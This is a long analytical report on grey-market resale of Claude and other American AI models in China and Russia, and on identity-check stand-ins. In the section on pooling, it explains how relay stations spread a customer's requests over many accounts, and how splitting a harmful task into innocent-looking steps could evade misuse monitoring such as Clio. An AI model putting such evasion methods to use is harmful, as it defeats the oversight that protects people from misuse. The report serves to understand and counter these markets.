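These rules still allowed Chinese-owned companies abroad to use Claude, so on 4 September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that the law in such regions can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever the companies operate. The payments company Ant Financial had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected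 to its Singapore business, according to people cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. In April 2026 Anthropic also began checking some users' identities.

OpenAI also bars users in China, but people there can generally keep a ChatGPT account by using a foreign phone number, a foreign payment method and a VPN to disguise their location. Claude users who take the same precautions often report sudden suspensions, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Many still think Claude is worth the trouble. Qian told WIRED that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones and that programmers could easily see the gap. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in early June 2026, people in China immediately began posting their impressions of it.

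### A chain of specialists

Someone who needs Claude briefly can buy a ready-made account on a Chinese shopping site. Anthropic locks many of these, so buyers use them mainly for short tests or occasional access, according to the Vietnamese anti-scam organisation Chống Lừa Đảo (2026). Developers who need Claude every day tend to use transfer stations, which take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

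Most participants in the supply chain Qian describes handle only one or two links. The account merchants rely on sellers of phone codes and payment cards, and sometimes on stand-ins. The transfer stations sell some of their access wholesale to retailers, who resell it to individuals. If Anthropic shuts down one station, the merchants still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

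*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes operators who run pools of dozens or hundreds of accounts and rent them to several stations, though many run both a pool and a station. Lenhard, a software engineer who used to fight this kind of abuse at work, found that almost every station runs on one of two open-source programs, which companies also use legitimately to share their own accounts among staff. Since anyone can install the software, accounts are probably scarcer, and Anthropic would do more damage to the resale market by finding the merchants and pools than by closing stations one at a time.

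The stations also break Chinese rules, which require AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian says that small operators usually escape punishment and that the Chinese government currently has little interest in stopping Chinese developers from using American models.

### How a dollar of Claude sells for 14 cents

Transfer stations commonly charge 1 yuan, or about 14 cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1. Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%.

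Much of the discount comes from Anthropic's pricing. Anthropic sells Claude both by the token and by monthly subscription, and heavy users get far more for their money with a subscription. A reseller can buy a $200 monthly plan and divide it among several customers. At 14 cents on the dollar, the reseller has to sell tokens with an official price of about $1,400 to recover the $200.

Suppose the plan provides tokens worth $2,000 a month at official prices. An honest subscriber who uses them all pays 10 cents per dollar's worth, while the reseller's customer, with an 86% discount, pays 14 cents. Heavy individual users may therefore do no better with the reseller than with Anthropic's own subscription. The reseller is much cheaper for people who would otherwise pay by the token, or who need too little to justify a subscription.

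Resellers also collect free credits. Qian reports that Anthropic gives $5 of credit to each new API account, which lets a developer's software send requests to the model. At 1 yuan per dollar of credit, that sells for about 71 cents. If a phone code costs the American average of 26 cents, the reseller has 45 cents left for other costs and profit. Hiring a stand-in to pass an identity check would turn this into a loss, even at the $3 that some of the Kenyan World ID workers charged. Checking identity on every new account should end the farming of free credits, even if resellers could still pay people to pass the check.

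Other accounts come with educational or corporate discounts, or belong to people who sell their unused allowance. Accounts bought with stolen credit cards cost the reseller almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how much of the supply they make up. Lenhard adds that some resellers reverse their payments after using the tokens, and that others send their customers' requests through unrelated companies' support chatbots, so those companies pay for them. In response to Lenhard's findings, the software developer Willison (2026) called on AI companies to let developers set strict spending limits.

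Lenhard found even lower prices than Qian. He tracks 49 stations, and the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), or less than 2 cents on the dollar. Even at 2 cents, a reseller would need to get $10,000 worth of tokens out of a $200 plan to cover its cost.

Stations with such prices may depend on stolen cards, or their customers may get less than they think. Most stations use software that multiplies each customer's usage by a number the operator chooses before deducting it from the customer's credit, so a dollar of credit may buy less than a dollar's worth of tokens. Customers may also use more tokens than they would if they bought from Anthropic directly. Anthropic charges much less for text it has recently processed, but a station that keeps switching accounts loses this saving, and the customer pays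 the full rate again. Qian could not tell how much of this extra usage is deliberate.

### Paying for one model and getting another

A transfer station can also save money by answering with a cheaper model. A customer who selects Anthropic's expensive Opus model sees only the answer, which might have come from a smaller Claude model or a Chinese one. Chinese users call the result "dumbed-down", but they find the substitution hard to prove.

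*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of such substitution. The researchers, most of them at CISPA, a German computer security centre, identified 17 resellers whose services appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. They then compared eight models from each of three resellers with the same models bought officially. All the models came from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the results are only indirect evidence about Claude.

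In the most widely quoted result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions in a medical exam correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Qian cites these figures as evidence of model swapping, but Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions, and they found the genuine Gemini model at all three resellers. They suspect that the resellers had reduced or turned off the model's reasoning to save money. The drop was also unusually large. On the same exam, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored within two percentage points of its official result at every reseller.

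The identification test gives better evidence of substitution, since 11 of the 24 products failed it. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 resembled a small open Chinese model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price. When the researchers ran the test on products whose true model they knew, it wrongly flagged only 3% of the genuine ones, so false alarms are unlikely to explain 11 failures.

If Claude resellers cheated equally often, a buyer choosing at random would get the right model 13 times in 24. A dollar's worth of genuine Claude would then cost about 26 cents instead of 14, still far below the official price. Paying more might not help. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy, although 24 products from three sellers are too few to rule out a link. Some websites now test whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises, but a reseller can pass the test and switch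 models the next day.

### Customers' conversations as a product

Every prompt and answer passes through the station's server, where the operator can keep a copy. Records of programming work are especially useful for training other models because they contain long sequences of decisions and code that people have checked. Several Chinese developers have said that cheap access serves mainly to attract customers and that most of the profit comes from selling these logs. Qian says it remains unverified whether operators do this systematically and who buys the logs. The newsletter article *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that her report as a whole rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

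Some support for the claim came four months later, when Anthropic said that Chinese AI companies had bought users' transcripts from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). So at least some resellers seem to sell logs, but we can't tell how much the sales contribute to the low prices without knowing what the buyers paid.

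AI companies can also use resold access to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic's terms forbid this for competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

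The figure of more than 20,000 accounts is a separate count and covers the network of a single reseller, which mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House treat such networks as if the AI companies had set them up for themselves, when most users are ordinary developers, students and academics. Anthropic's statement is closer to her view than she suggests, because it describes commercial services that the companies paid to use.

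The copying continued after February. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of holding more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That is about 26 conversations per account per day, which one busy programmer could plausibly reach, so that number alone would not have made each account look suspicious. By September, Anthropic had accused seven companies and linked 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation.

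Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in publicising the threat. American security agencies have since made similar accusations. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes a joint report in which the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA name six Chinese companies and date their campaigns to late 2024 or earlier.

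### What pooling hides

AI companies try to prevent misuse partly by watching for suspicious behaviour and closing the accounts responsible. Both are harder when Anthropic sees only the transfer station, which may send requests from dozens of customers through one account and scatter a single customer's requests across hundreds.

Suppose a customer sends 50 requests for a dangerous project, and the station spreads them at random over 500 accounts. Most of the accounts used would receive only one. If Anthropic reviewed any account that made five suspicious requests, it would soon notice the customer if they used a personal account, but would almost certainly miss them if they used the station.

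Anthropic also has a system called Clio that looks for patterns across accounts. It once found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. Qian argues that Clio would have more trouble catching someone who split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and sent them through different accounts. Those steps may have little in common, while spam is repetitive enough to stand out.

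Anthropic can still recognise a dangerous conversation and refuse to continue it, whichever pooled account it comes from, because a request to a model normally includes the conversation so far. Pooling does more to weaken monitoring that depends on connecting separate conversations or knowing who the user is. For example, Anthropic can't distinguish a researcher with a good reason to ask about a virus from anyone else in the pool.

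Anthropic can sometimes identify the customer anyway. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Coordinated timing and shared payment methods also exposed DeepSeek's accounts. But even the smallest of the three campaigns involved 150,000 exchanges, and someone who sends 50 requests leaves far less evidence.

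Bans are also much less effective, because the station sends a customer's next request through a different account. The station could ban the customer, but it has little reason to turn away business, and Anthropic doesn't know which customer to report to it. Someone planning a serious crime would still take a risk by using a station, because the operator may keep the prompts alongside a WeChat or Alipay payment record. Some Chinese developers already warn of blackmail.

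### The market after a year of enforcement

The trade was easy to find in autumn 2026. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's Haidian district were selling access to Claude and other American models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which relies on a South Korean newspaper's account of that investigation, puts the number of resellers nationwide at tens of thousands but doesn't explain how they were counted. The figure is more believable if it includes small retailers on shopping sites, since Lenhard tracks only 49 stations.

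Anthropic's spokesman, Michael Aciman, told WIRED that the company uses a changing set of detection systems, including identity checks, and works to disrupt the networks that supply access to China. In its February statement, Anthropic said that it was sharing information with other AI companies and cloud providers, and that it had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the three routes fraudsters had exploited most often.

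If these measures were making accounts much scarcer, prices should have risen. The available figures show no sign of this:

| Date | Price as a share of the official price | What was on sale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | mostly 70% to 109% | OpenAI and Google models at three resellers | Zhang and colleagues |
| May 2026 | usually 10% to 30% | Claude | Qian |
| June 2026 | 2% to 6% | American models at the ten cheapest of 49 stations | Lenhard |
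| October 2026 | 10% | American models | 안 |

The last figure comes from the headline of 안 (2026), *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a Korean column about The Information's investigation. The rows cover different sellers and models, so they can't show that prices fell, but they make a large increase between May and October unlikely. Prices could also stay low while service gets worse, for example if stations replaced lost Claude accounts with cheaper models. Nobody appears to have repeated the CISPA tests on Claude, so there is no way to check whether this happened.

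Enforcement disrupts some users and sellers. The Information reported that a co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude's programming tool in April 2026, the same week Anthropic announced its identity checks, and switched to OpenAI's tool. He didn't know whether the checks were the cause. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by April 2026, but the reason is also unknown.

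IANS reports that some resellers now also create shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service. A shell company costs much more to set up than an account verified with a phone code, but its contract can serve many customers. If forming the company cost $5,000 and it supplied 1,000 customers before Anthropic cut it off, the setup cost would be $5 per customer.

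A shell company also leaves more for investigators to find, such as a registered address, a bank account and a signed contract. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the American government already has the tools to pursue the resellers. Those tools should work best against companies and bank accounts in the United States. An operator in Beijing who never leaves China has less to fear from an American court, and may be able to replace a lost company the way other resellers replace lost accounts.

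## Claude's identity check and the people hired to pass it

Setting up a shell company makes sense for a reseller with many customers. Someone who wants a single Claude subscription is more likely to run into the identity check that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, and may pay a stand-in to pass it. News outlets began reporting prices for this service in November. In Russia, having someone pass the check costs roughly $50 to $63, and in China a ready-made account costs $49 to $336, depending on the subscription plan.

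### Who has to take the check

At launch, users had to hold up their identity document while taking a live selfie, according to TechNode's *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access* (2026). Anthropic introduced the check gradually, and users might see it when they tried certain advanced features or during routine platform checks. It normally takes less than five minutes. Anthropic refuses photocopies, scans and digital identity cards. Persona's software turns the selfie into a template of the face's geometry and compares it with the photograph on the document.

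Anthropic then added the check to its privacy policy, effective 8 July. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to the consumer plans, which are Free, Pro and Max. It exempts the Team and Enterprise plans and the Developer Platform, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. But Anthropic can still check businesses under other terms. By August its help page also described a business verification, for which an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. The person acting for the organisation must show a physical identity document and may have to take a selfie, so a shell company might need a stand-in too.

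Anthropic's help page lists certain capabilities, routine checks and legal compliance as reasons for an identity check, which could cover almost anyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026) reports a narrower description from Anthropic spokesperson Thariq Shihipar. He said the requirement applies to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic has flagged for possible violations but not banned, and that the check gives them a way to appeal. The Miami Herald points out that Anthropic has not explained what leads it to flag an account.

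If Shihipar's description is right, many people face the check after they have already paid for an account. A reseller with half a month left on a $20 plan would lose only $10 by abandoning the account, and could open another with a phone code for much less than a stand-in costs. With 25 days left on a $200 plan, the reseller would lose about $167, so hiring a stand-in for $50 or $60 would be worthwhile. The average cost per account also depends on what share of accounts Anthropic checks. If it checks one in ten and a stand-in costs $56, a reseller who hires one for every check spends an average of $5.60 per account.

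An ordinary user may pay even when a reseller would not, because the account also contains saved conversations and unfinished work.

### Accounts closed after a Russian passport

In late October 2026, users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had closed their accounts immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected several cases. One subscriber was in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa and used Claude for work. Anthropic charged him for his subscription two days before closing his account. Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems. Another user could still export old conversations but not send new messages, and appealed without success.

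These users suspected that their nationality was the reason. Anthropic's published rules restrict where people may use Claude and don't mention citizenship. The company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them. Some people with Chinese passports have passed the check, although China isn't a supported country either. This suggests that Anthropic doesn't bar citizens of every unsupported country, though it could be treating Russians differently.

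Anthropic may instead be using the passport as one piece of evidence about where someone lives. That would fit Meduza's report that the closures affected Russians abroad who had no residence permit in another country. It would also fit Anthropic's letter to the user in Georgia, which referred to "a large number of signals" that the account had broken its usage policy. Anthropic may also ban an account opened in an unsupported country, so a user who signed up in Moscow and later emigrated could lose access for that reason.

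The complaints can't settle the question, because people who pass have little reason to post about it. But the complaints probably affected demand. A Russian user who read them would conclude that showing a genuine Russian passport was risky, and might look for someone with a passport from another country.

### Paid verification in Russia

Baza reported a market in verifications on 25 November, four weeks after Meduza's article. Life.ru links the demand to mass checks that Russian users began to face in October. The intermediaries find someone to take the check in place of the account's owner, so the fee of 4,000 to 5,000 roubles apparently covers the check but not the subscription. The fee is $50 to $63 at 80 roubles to the dollar, or $40 to $50 at 100.

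*Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* (Antipov, 2026) gives the same prices and adds that the intermediaries look for migrants from countries where Claude is officially available. This explains why they recruit Tajik, Kyrgyz and Uzbek workers instead of Russians, who would probably be easier to find. Antipov's article appeared a day after Baza's and has the same details, so it probably doesn't independently confirm the prices.

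Life.ru doesn't report what the workers earn. The Kenyans who had their irises scanned for World IDs received between 2.5% and 7.5% of the sale price, which would be $1.40 to $4.20 of a $56 fee. Building workers in Russia can probably earn more than that in an hour and may ask for more, but even if they received triple the higher figure, the intermediary would keep over $40.

The customer bears most of the risk. Life.ru warns that people who pay for verification may still lose their accounts. Белый (2026), in the Izvestia article *Код вне доступа*, reports that fraudsters have begun selling fake Claude accounts and that Russians are overpaying for accounts that may not work. If only half of all purchases produced a working account, the average cost of a working account would rise from $56 to $112.

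### Accounts in Indonesian names

Chinese account merchants reacted sooner. By May 2026, a month after the check began, some were recruiting people in poorer countries to pass it, according to Qian. In November the Hong Kong news outlet HK01 found advertisements for Claude accounts verified by Indonesians, according to Antipov's *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (2026). The accounts cost 350 to 2,400 yuan depending on the plan, or about $49 to $336 at 14 cents to the yuan. The sellers did not guarantee that Anthropic would leave them open.

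A story about where such accounts might come from attracted more attention than the advertisements. A user of RedNote, a Chinese social network, claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers there cash to verify Claude accounts in person. Antipov, citing the Indonesian outlet Tirto.id, reports no independent confirmation of any completed deal. Bhyllabus l'énigme's *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (2026), an Indonesian blog post, likewise found no confirmation from Anthropic or the police.

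The story grew as people retold it. By 8 December, iFeng's *被Claude封号逼疯的中国人，已经飞去非洲农村收账号了* (2026) described the traveller teaching village women to use smartphones before they took the check, and a trade stretching to Africa and the Middle East. The piece is a humorous column that opens with an imaginary grandmotherly programmer in Burundi. It shows how widely the joke had spread among Chinese users but is poor evidence that anybody is buying accounts in African villages.

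The journey would make commercial sense, however. Suppose it cost $500, the traveller paid each villager $10, and each verification added $29 to the price of an account. The traveller would make $19 per account and recover the cost of the trip after 27 accounts, which would take nine hours at 20 minutes per person, including explanations. A recruiter based in a town could do the same work without travelling, which is one reason to doubt that many merchants operate as the post describes.

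HK01's advertisements are better evidence than the post because they show that sellers were at least offering Indonesian accounts. They do not show whether the accounts worked or whether the people named on them had agreed to it.

Some buyers considered fake documents instead. Antipov reports that members of Chinese-language forums discussed services that generate them with AI. They complained about the quality of the images and warned that the operators might keep the photographs customers uploaded. Buyers who fear this kind of identity theft may prefer to pay to use another person's identity.

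Persona also adapted in September by introducing Escalated Verifications, which lets companies re-examine suspicious checks after they are complete. Antipov cautions that nobody outside the companies knows whether Anthropic uses it or how well it identifies stand-ins. If it does catch them, it could make verification much more expensive per day by shortening account lifetimes. A $56 verification costs $1.87 a day if the account lasts 30 days, but $18.67 a day if Anthropic closes it after three.

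### How much of the price pays for identity

The Russian price covers only the check, which the customer buys on top of a subscription, while the Chinese price varies with the plan and so presumably includes the subscription. To compare them, we have to subtract the subscription from the Chinese price. This leaves the identity premium, the extra amount the buyer pays because someone else passed the check.

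If Pro costs $20 a month, the largest Max plan costs $200, and each Chinese account includes one prepaid month, the identity premium is $49 − $20 = $29 for the cheapest account and $336 − $200 = $136 for the most expensive.

The difference is odd, because a villager's face scan should cost the same whichever plan the account is on. The seller may charge more for the top plan to cover the risk that Anthropic closes the account, with $200 of prepaid use, before anyone buys it. Or the top price may include more than a month's subscription. If the true premium were also $29 for that account, the remaining $307 would pay for about a month and a half of the $200 plan. The cheapest account is therefore probably a better guide to the cost of the identity. If that account came without a paid subscription, the premium would be the full $49.

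A one-time premium matters less the longer the account lasts. Let F be the premium, c the monthly subscription and T the number of months. The premium is less than 10% of what the buyer has spent on the subscription when:

F < 0.1 × c × T, or T > 10F / c

On these assumptions, the account has to last this long:

| Purchase | Monthly subscription | Identity premium | Months until the premium is below 10% |
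|---|---|---|---|
| Russian verification, Pro | $20 | $50 to $63 | 25 to 31 |
| Russian verification, largest Max plan | $200 | $50 to $63 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| Cheapest Chinese account | $20 | $29 | 14.5 |
| Most expensive Chinese account | $200 | $136 | 6.8 |

Anthropic's check is less than eight months old, so no Pro account has yet lasted that long after a stand-in verified it. A Russian customer who loses a Pro account after a month has paid $56 for the verification, nearly three times the $20 subscription. On the $200 plan, the same verification adds 28% to the first month's cost.

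The premium therefore affects people who want only a little access, such as students and hobbyists, the most. They can avoid most of it by sharing, since 20 customers of a transfer station would each pay only $2.80 of a $56 premium. A professional programmer who needs a whole $200 plan will hardly notice the premium if the account lasts until spring.

These sums leave out the prepaid use a buyer loses when Anthropic closes an account mid-month. A buyer who expects early closures might do better to start with the cheaper plan and upgrade later, even though the premium is a larger share of that plan's price.

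### What the stand-in risks

The check takes a stand-in a few minutes, but Persona keeps the images of their document and face. Anthropic can look at these images when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't use them to train its models, but it will share them when the law requires. If the buyer uses Claude to commit a crime, the police may receive the name of a building worker or a villager who has never used Claude and would then have to explain that a stranger typed the prompts.

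Most buyers probably want help with programming, so few stand-ins are likely to hear from the police. But a migrant worker who does could lose the right to stay in Russia, and a few dollars does not compensate for even a small chance of deportation. The intermediary may know about this risk but has little reason to mention it.

The stand-in may also have no control over the account. Bhyllabus l'énigme warns that a recruiter who sets up the email address, password and recovery number can lock the stand-in out from the first day. One version of Anthropic's help page tells users to log in to appeal against a ban, which a stand-in without the password can't do. If Anthropic refuses to verify the same person again, the stand-in may also be unable to open a Claude account later.

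Recruiters who have photographed a villager's identity card and face may also try the pictures with other companies. A fraudulent bank account or loan could do the villager far more harm than a Claude account used by a stranger. Bhyllabus l'énigme compares the Sumatra story with another unverified one, in which people signed up poor villagers for a share-trading app that gave new customers 100,000 rupiah (roughly $6) in free shares. The recruiters sold the shares and gave the villagers rice. The blog stresses that the stories are unconnected, but the villagers in both would have had little idea what their identities were worth.

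It also argues against calling such people stupid. Cash in hand can seem more real than a digital risk they can't see, especially to someone short of money. A person who understood the risks might still reasonably accept $10 for a few minutes' work. But recruiters are unlikely to explain the risks, and the stand-in may not be able to back out afterwards.

The check itself creates some of the risk, because people can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password. The Miami Herald reports that Anthropic sets the retention period for the documents Persona holds, but that a spokesperson for the company gave no time for their deletion. Roblox, another Persona customer, says it deletes users' images immediately. Separately, The Next Web reports that about 2,500 Persona files were accessible on a server authorised for US government use, though it is unclear how sensitive they were.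 Honest users face the same risk, but they get access to Claude in return.

The law offers stand-ins little practical help. Illinois, for instance, lets courts penalise companies $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting facial geometry without proper consent. That is hundreds of times what a stand-in might earn, but the law is unlikely to help a villager in Sumatra. Anthropic's policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, also treats verification as the user's choice, but a stand-in's choice may depend entirely on what the recruiter says the selfie is for.

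Anthropic could reduce these harms by letting people close any account verified with their face, after a fresh selfie and without a password. Buyers would then have to worry that a stand-in might close the account, much as a World ID seller can return to an Orb. But an angry relative with access to the owner's document and face, or a thief with a convincing fake, could try to close an honest user's account. Anthropic could also explain during the check, in the language of the person's document, that the account will be linked to them, which might put off some stand-ins who had misunderstood the job.

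### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released the two models, its most advanced at the time. It had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models for everyone, as Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* explains. The Next Web describes the order as an export control and mentions reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised security concerns about Anthropic's models with the White House.

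Anthropic had been checking identity documents since April, but only for some of its tens of millions of monthly users, so the checks didn't give it a list of its American users. If 20 million people had tried to verify over the following days and 5% had failed because of blurred photos or expired cards, a million would have needed help.

The check also accepts documents that don't prove citizenship, such as American driving licences, which foreign residents can hold. To enforce the order, Anthropic would have needed to insist on passports or other proof of nationality, which would have excluded Americans who had none to hand. When a company builds Claude into its own product, Anthropic knows the company but not necessarily the product's users, so the company would have had to check their nationality as well.

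Switching the models off was therefore the only quick way to be sure of obeying the order. Because this cut off all users, it also stopped every foreign user, including those with stand-ins.

The government later lifted the order. Relations had begun to improve within days of the shutdown, when President Donald Trump met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, around the G7 summit and signalled that he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security. The Next Web reported this on 22 June but said it was unclear whether the pressure on Anthropic to verify its users would also ease.

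Some observers connected the new privacy policy with the order because it became public at about the same time. Shihipar said the policy was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout." The dates mostly support this. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, four days before the order. The Next Web gives 17 June for the identity verification policy, which may be a different document. Either way, the check itself had begun two months earlier, so the order can't have caused it, although it may have given Anthropic a reason to use it more widely.

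Suppose the order had stayed in force and Anthropic had reopened the models to anyone who could show an American passport. The check would have examined the nationality of the person in front of the camera. If that person was a stand-in, Anthropic would have learned nothing about the nationality of the person typing the prompts. The following table compares such a rule with one that refused only Russian passports, assuming that each document is genuine and matches the face:

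| Person using Claude | Passport shown | Rule refusing Russian passports | Rule accepting only American passports |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in Chicago | their own | accepted | accepted |
| Russian in New Zealand | their own | refused | refused |
| Russian in Moscow | a Tajik stand-in's | accepted | refused |
| Russian in Moscow | an American stand-in's | accepted | accepted |

The first rule would exclude a Russian living in a supported country but allow one in Moscow who had hired a Tajik worker. The second would make that worker useless to the intermediary, who would have to find an American instead. So a stricter nationality rule can make access more expensive, even though it doesn't reveal who is using the account.

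The increase could be large, because an American would probably want much more than a few dollars. Wages are higher in the United States, and American prosecutors could reach the stand-in. Suppose the stand-in charged $300 and the intermediary added $50. On the $200 plan, the premium would take 17.5 months to fall to 10% of the subscription cost, compared with about three months at current Russian prices. At that price, many programmers would switch to another company's model. A foreign government that wanted one account would barely notice the extra $300 and might worry more that the American could go to the FBI.

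## OpenAI's verified organisations and trusted access for security work

Anthropic uses its consumer identity check mostly to decide whether people can keep an ordinary Claude account. OpenAI also uses identity checks to decide who gets more access than the public. In April 2025 it began asking API customers to show identification before using its most advanced models. In February 2026 it added a programme for security specialists, now called Daybreak, whose members get fewer refusals for requests about hacking.

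### One document, one organisation

OpenAI groups its API customers into organisations, which can be as small as one programmer. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reports that when verification launched, one person could verify an organisation with a government document from a supported country, and that each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its rules. It didn't tell IT Brew which threats it had in mind, but in January of that year, Bloomberg had reported that Microsoft researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through the API.

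OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists the accepted documents, including passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and work permits. The document must be physical and in date. OpenAI refuses scans, screenshots, digital driving licences and student cards. It may also ask for a selfie, and some customers have to supply their company's legal name, address and tax or registration number. Customers who fail verification keep the access they already had.

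The 90-day limit forces a reseller to find more people, and how many depends on how quickly OpenAI closes accounts. If a reseller wants to keep N organisations running and each lasts L days on average, it has to verify N / L new ones a day. Each stand-in can verify one every 90 days, so the reseller needs:

stand-ins = 90 × N / L

To keep 100 organisations running at once, the reseller would need 300 stand-ins if each organisation lasted 30 days. If each lasted 180 days, 50 people would be enough, because each person could verify a second organisation while the first was still open. Without a limit on how often someone can verify an organisation, one person could verify all of them.

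However, the same 300 people could keep verifying new organisations unless OpenAI also refused anyone whose earlier organisation it had closed. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* still described the 90-day limit in June 2026, but by August OpenAI allowed each person to verify only one account or organisation, and warned that further attempts might lead to blocked access. The reseller in the example would now need about 1,217 different people a year.

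Both versions of the limit cause problems for some honest customers. The forum post *OpenAI Non-Announcement* complained that the 90-day rule applied however many organisations a person ran, and made no allowance for companies whose managers change. In another post, *Unable to reset the verification link*, a user described spending over a month trying to verify a work account while paying for access through a personal one. Another user guessed that the 90-day limit was the cause. If so, waiting could solve the problem, but it would not help under the stricter rule.

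Only one person has to pass the check for everyone who uses the organisation's account. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that the check verifies organisations, not individual users, and called it a "baby step". A reseller that can send all its customers' requests through one large account needs only one stand-in, whatever the limit per person. The limit is more effective against someone who wants many separate accounts, either to collect a benefit on each or to avoid losing everything if one account is closed.

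### Two layers of refusals

A request to find vulnerabilities in software could come from its owner or from someone planning to break into it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this as the reason for treating verified security workers differently. The programme began as a pilot on 5 February, with a separate invitation-only scheme for people who needed more permissive models.

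By April OpenAI was expanding trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate for one company to decide who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI prefers "clear, objective criteria" such as KYC, which it hopes to automate over time. Such criteria are fairer to an unknown researcher than relying on personal connections, but an intermediary can read them and recruit people who meet them. A reviewer who uses judgement is harder to prepare for, but is also slower and more likely to favour applicants from famous employers.

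In August OpenAI divided the programme into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's public models have filters that screen requests about hacking, and OpenAI also trains the models to refuse some requests. Blue gave access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without the filters. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how much difference this made on a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a log-in or combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. The test is OpenAI's own and measures whether the model responds, not whether the answer works. Still, it suggests that someone seeking help with a sophisticated attack would have gained almost nothing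 by renting a Blue account.

The levels have become more complicated since then, as OpenAI has released stronger models. By late November, according to OpenAI's help page, they worked like this:

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | no application | all general models, with ordinary safeguards |
| Blue | individuals and organisations | fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models |
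| Red | organisations only | fewer refusals from the stronger general models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Red with separate approval | Red organisations that OpenAI selects | access to GPT-6 Cyber |

A few individuals have Red access as an exception, but others can't apply for it. Someone who can provide only a passport and a face scan could therefore get Blue access at most. Blue is still useful to an attacker because finding vulnerabilities is one of its intended uses, and GPT-6 Sol may answer more of the advanced requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

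### Identity, employer and purpose

Individual applicants verify their identity through Persona, which also checks Claude users. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government document, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. These checks make it difficult to apply anonymously or with an invented identity, but not to apply through a willing stand-in.

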